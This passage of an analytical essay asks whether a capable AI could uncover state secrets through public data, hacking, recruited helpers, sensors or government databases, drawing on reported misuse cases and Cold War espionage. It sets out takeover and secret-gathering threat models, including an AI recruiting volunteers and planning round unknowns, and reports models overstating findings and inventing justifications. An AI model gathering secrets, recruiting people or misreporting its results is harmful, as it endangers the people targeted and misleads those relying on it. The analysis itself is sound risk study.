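Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some predictions are impossible at any level of intelligence. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error of a thousandth of a millimetre exceeds a centimetre after six collisions. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend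 the prediction by only four or five collisions.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, even a superintelligence might not foresee a leader's decision, though chaos would not prevent it from discovering a missile that is already in a shed.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also see limits to what intelligence can achieve. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because good forecasters are already close to the limit set by chance. The result of a future election is a mystery, so this prediction has little bearing on secrets. They leave out military AI, partly because its capabilities are classified.

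### Public data and commercial imagery

An AI can start with what people publish or sell. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that what protects many people and facilities is "not secrecy so much as cost". The clues are already online or for sale, but analysts who can piece them together are scarce and expensive. In one test, the company gave models simulated posts from several social media platforms and asked which accounts belonged to the same person. A typical set ran to 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 11 minutes to produce its full assessment.

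Models have also become very good at working out where a photograph was taken. When Anthropic tested them on 6,000 pictures from social media without search tools, Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres. In an earlier study, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game of locating street scenes, had a median error of 151 kilometres, though they saw different pictures and could look around. Mythos Preview placed only 23.7 per cent of the photographs to within a kilometre, so an analyst would usually need another clue to find the building.

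People also reveal where they live by what they write. Anthropic gave six models a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users. At least one model reliably placed 135 of these users within a kilometre of home, and 95 of the 135 had mentioned something like a dormitory or a street name. Another 17 had revealed their location through slang, local sports teams and the like. Bin Laden's house had no internet connection, so this method would have had no posts from there to analyse.

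Someone who knows about these methods can remove the clues or plant false ones. For example, *GeoCloak* (2026) proposes altering peripheral details of a photograph to hide its location while preserving its meaning. Models can also give false reasons for their answers. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with expert GeoGuessr players and found that the best model named the right country 91.2 per cent of the time, against 97.3 per cent for the world champion. But models often justified even correct answers with details that were not in the picture, so an analyst would find it hard to tell which answers to trust.

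Commercial satellite images and transponder signals can reveal the number and location of large pieces of equipment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iran-linked user who had Claude help track American naval forces. The user combined scripts for searching satellite imagery, ship and aircraft transponder codes, and captions from public military photographs.

Better analysis of satellite images cannot show what is inside a building, and the U-2's film had the same limit. A crew can switch off the ship's transponder or broadcast a false position, and an army can set out decoys or move its launchers between satellite passes.

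### Network intrusion

An AI could obtain the kinds of documents that Tolkachev and Kuklinski photographed by breaking into computer networks, if the documents are stored on a machine it can reach. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including searching the victims' systems, copying data and sorting it by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, they spent 2 to 10 minutes on decisions while Claude worked for one to four hours.

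The spies got Claude's help by pretending to be security company employees who were testing defences. Claude claimed to have found passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the spies had to check its results, as a case officer has to check an agent's reports.

In 2026 Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that had automated much of its work. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian, and AI agents rebuilt its tools whenever security software detected them. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. This gave it the system's architecture, parts list and suppliers, and details of an unannounced product. Tolkachev supplied design secrets of the same kind. Nobody has shown that the stolen secrets changed a Russian weapon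 or a battle, and Anthropic can see how people use its models but usually can't see what they do with the results.

AI has also become better at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known software flaws. Its advantage in finding new flaws is less clear, because companies with access to it were also spending much more on the search. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so better hacking models do not necessarily lead to more stolen secrets.

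A network intruder cannot copy a plan that exists only on paper. Soviet officials carried their plans for Cuba by hand, and doing so would still keep plans from an intruder. Defenders can also leave false files on a network, and an intruder may trust these more than an agent's report because nobody offered them. An AI may not need to break in if people use it as an assistant and let it read their mail and documents.

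### Persuaded or paid people

A human helper can report what a leader said in private or open a safe that can't be reached over a network. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user whose aims matched those of the Chinese government tried to recruit people in Syria to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The user copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, and Claude picked out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It then drafted approaches in Syrian Arabic, which the user did not speak, and translated the replies as they came in. The user offered money for information. Claude declined some requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic does not report any successful recruitment.

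People linked to an Iranian opposition group went further in hiding their use of AI. They had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that participants in existing tests of AI persuasion have little at stake. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, whereas a spy may risk execution.

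AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses stories in which an isolated AI makes a remark that changes someone's tone of voice, which starts a chain of events too complicated for people to follow. If small differences in people's brains can change what they do, nobody could reliably plan such a chain.

A spymaster does not always need to be exceptionally persuasive. Penkovsky, Tolkachev and Kuklinski all volunteered. To attract volunteers, an AI would need to be easy to reach, able to pay and convincing as someone worth helping. It could also approach many people. If each had a one in a thousand chance of agreeing, approaching 3,000 people would give it about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one helper, but any of them could report it to the police.

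An AI that recruits this way is an easy target for double agents. If it knows its sources only online, it may be unable to tell an informant from a counterintelligence officer or another AI. Once it is likely enough that the enemy controls a source, acting on that source's reports is worse than guessing. An AI that pays strangers for secrets also gives them a reason to invent some.

### Robots and sensors

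To detect a physical trace, an AI needs an instrument in the right place, like the weather plane's filter papers in 1949. It could use instruments others have already installed, as the Russian group did when it gained access to live streams from its victims' cameras. Drones and ground robots could go where there are no cameras, though someone has to build them and get them close enough. They can find equipment or follow a car, but they cannot observe a decision before anyone acts on it.

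Hiding from autonomous drones is still fairly easy in some conditions. Anthropic had models write software to guide a simulated drone into a vehicle. Using software from the best model, Claude Opus 5, the drone hit a brightly coloured parked vehicle on 80 per cent of launches, but hit a drab one on only 8 per cent in a harder test. No model dealt consistently with camouflage, decoys or evasive driving. These were tests of guidance rather than reconnaissance, but a reconnaissance drone also has to recognise things people are trying to hide.

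Other traces are much harder to fake. An army can park wooden missiles in a field, but it cannot easily produce the mixture of radioactive fragments that a nuclear explosion leaves. An AI would do best to compare readings from several kinds of sensor, because anyone trying to deceive it would then have to fake them all.

### Whether anyone can deny access

The people who run an AI can cut off its tools, and the owners of a secret can protect it. Anthropic banned the accounts described in its reports, but a company can ban users only from models it runs itself, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In his reading, the agencies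 believe that powerful hacking AI can no longer be kept out of malicious hands.

A secret is easiest to protect when few people know it. Suppose each person who knows a plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving it away, independently of the others. The chance that it leaks is about 0.6 per cent if six people know it and 26 per cent if 300 do. Now suppose AI makes it so much easier to approach people and search their computers that each person's chance rises to 1 per cent. The chance of a leak rises to only about 6 per cent with six people, but to 95 per cent with 300.

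Perhaps six or seven Iraqi officials knew that Saddam had given up his weapons, and a secret known to so few could still be safe from an AI. A government planning to invade its neighbour has to give orders to many more people. It can choose the date late and tell few people until then, but it cannot protect all its designs, bases and correspondence this way. Complete isolation can keep an AI ignorant of such facts. It would be unwise to assume that a highly capable AI with an internet connection, money and people willing to work for it would not learn them.

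### Acting without the secret

An AI might also be able to do without some secrets. In the example of a weapon at one of ten sites, the commander could search only one, so a perfect report was worth up to 90 million dollars to her. If she could instead search the sites one after another for 5 million dollars each, she would find the weapon after 5.5 searches on average, at a cost of 27.5 million. A perfect report would then save her only 22.5 million, a quarter of its previous value, provided the owner did not move the weapon when the searches began.

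Resources can therefore take the place of information. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. A skilful planner can also choose a plan that works whatever the secret turns out to be. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader suggested asking an AI for plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that limits on prediction would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity and taking over. People already plan like this to some extent. A country that keeps its reserves mobilised does not need to know the date of an attack, though not knowing makes its defence much more expensive.

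This works only if the planner has thought of the important possibilities and is able to prepare for them. Kennedy's advisers, for example, discussed invading Cuba without knowing about the short-range nuclear weapons there. A better planner might have allowed for them, but there may have been no way to invade that was safe whether or not the weapons were there. In that case, the choice depended on a fact that only the Soviets knew. Searching also becomes hopeless when there are too many places to search. A commander may be able to search ten sites, but nobody could have raided millions of Pakistani houses to find bin Laden.

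### Secrets that states hand over

Governments may connect an AI to the information their own services collect, and some have begun to do so. Anthropic found that a Chinese municipal cyber police unit had used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. A consultant used Claude to build a system for Mali's intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. An AI model on the service's own computers writes a dossier on any telephone number an official enters. The consultant dropped the warrant requirement from this part. Anthropic banned the consultant but could not switch off the finished system.

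An AI with such access could learn a lot about a state's own citizens. But the state's files on a rival's secrets would contain only what its spies, satellites and codebreakers had found, along with whatever the rival had planted. An AI that read the CIA's files in 2002 would have found Curveball's reports and might have given more weight to the doubts about him. But it would still have needed someone to go to Djerf al-Naddaf to find out whether trailers could drive through the wall there.

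Officials can limit what such an AI learns by running it on an isolated computer and giving it only the files for one task. It then cannot compare them with other files or send them elsewhere without help. The rules at Los Alamos similarly restricted the technician Oscar Seborer. But intelligence services will want an AI to find connections across all their files, which requires access more like that of Klaus Fuchs.
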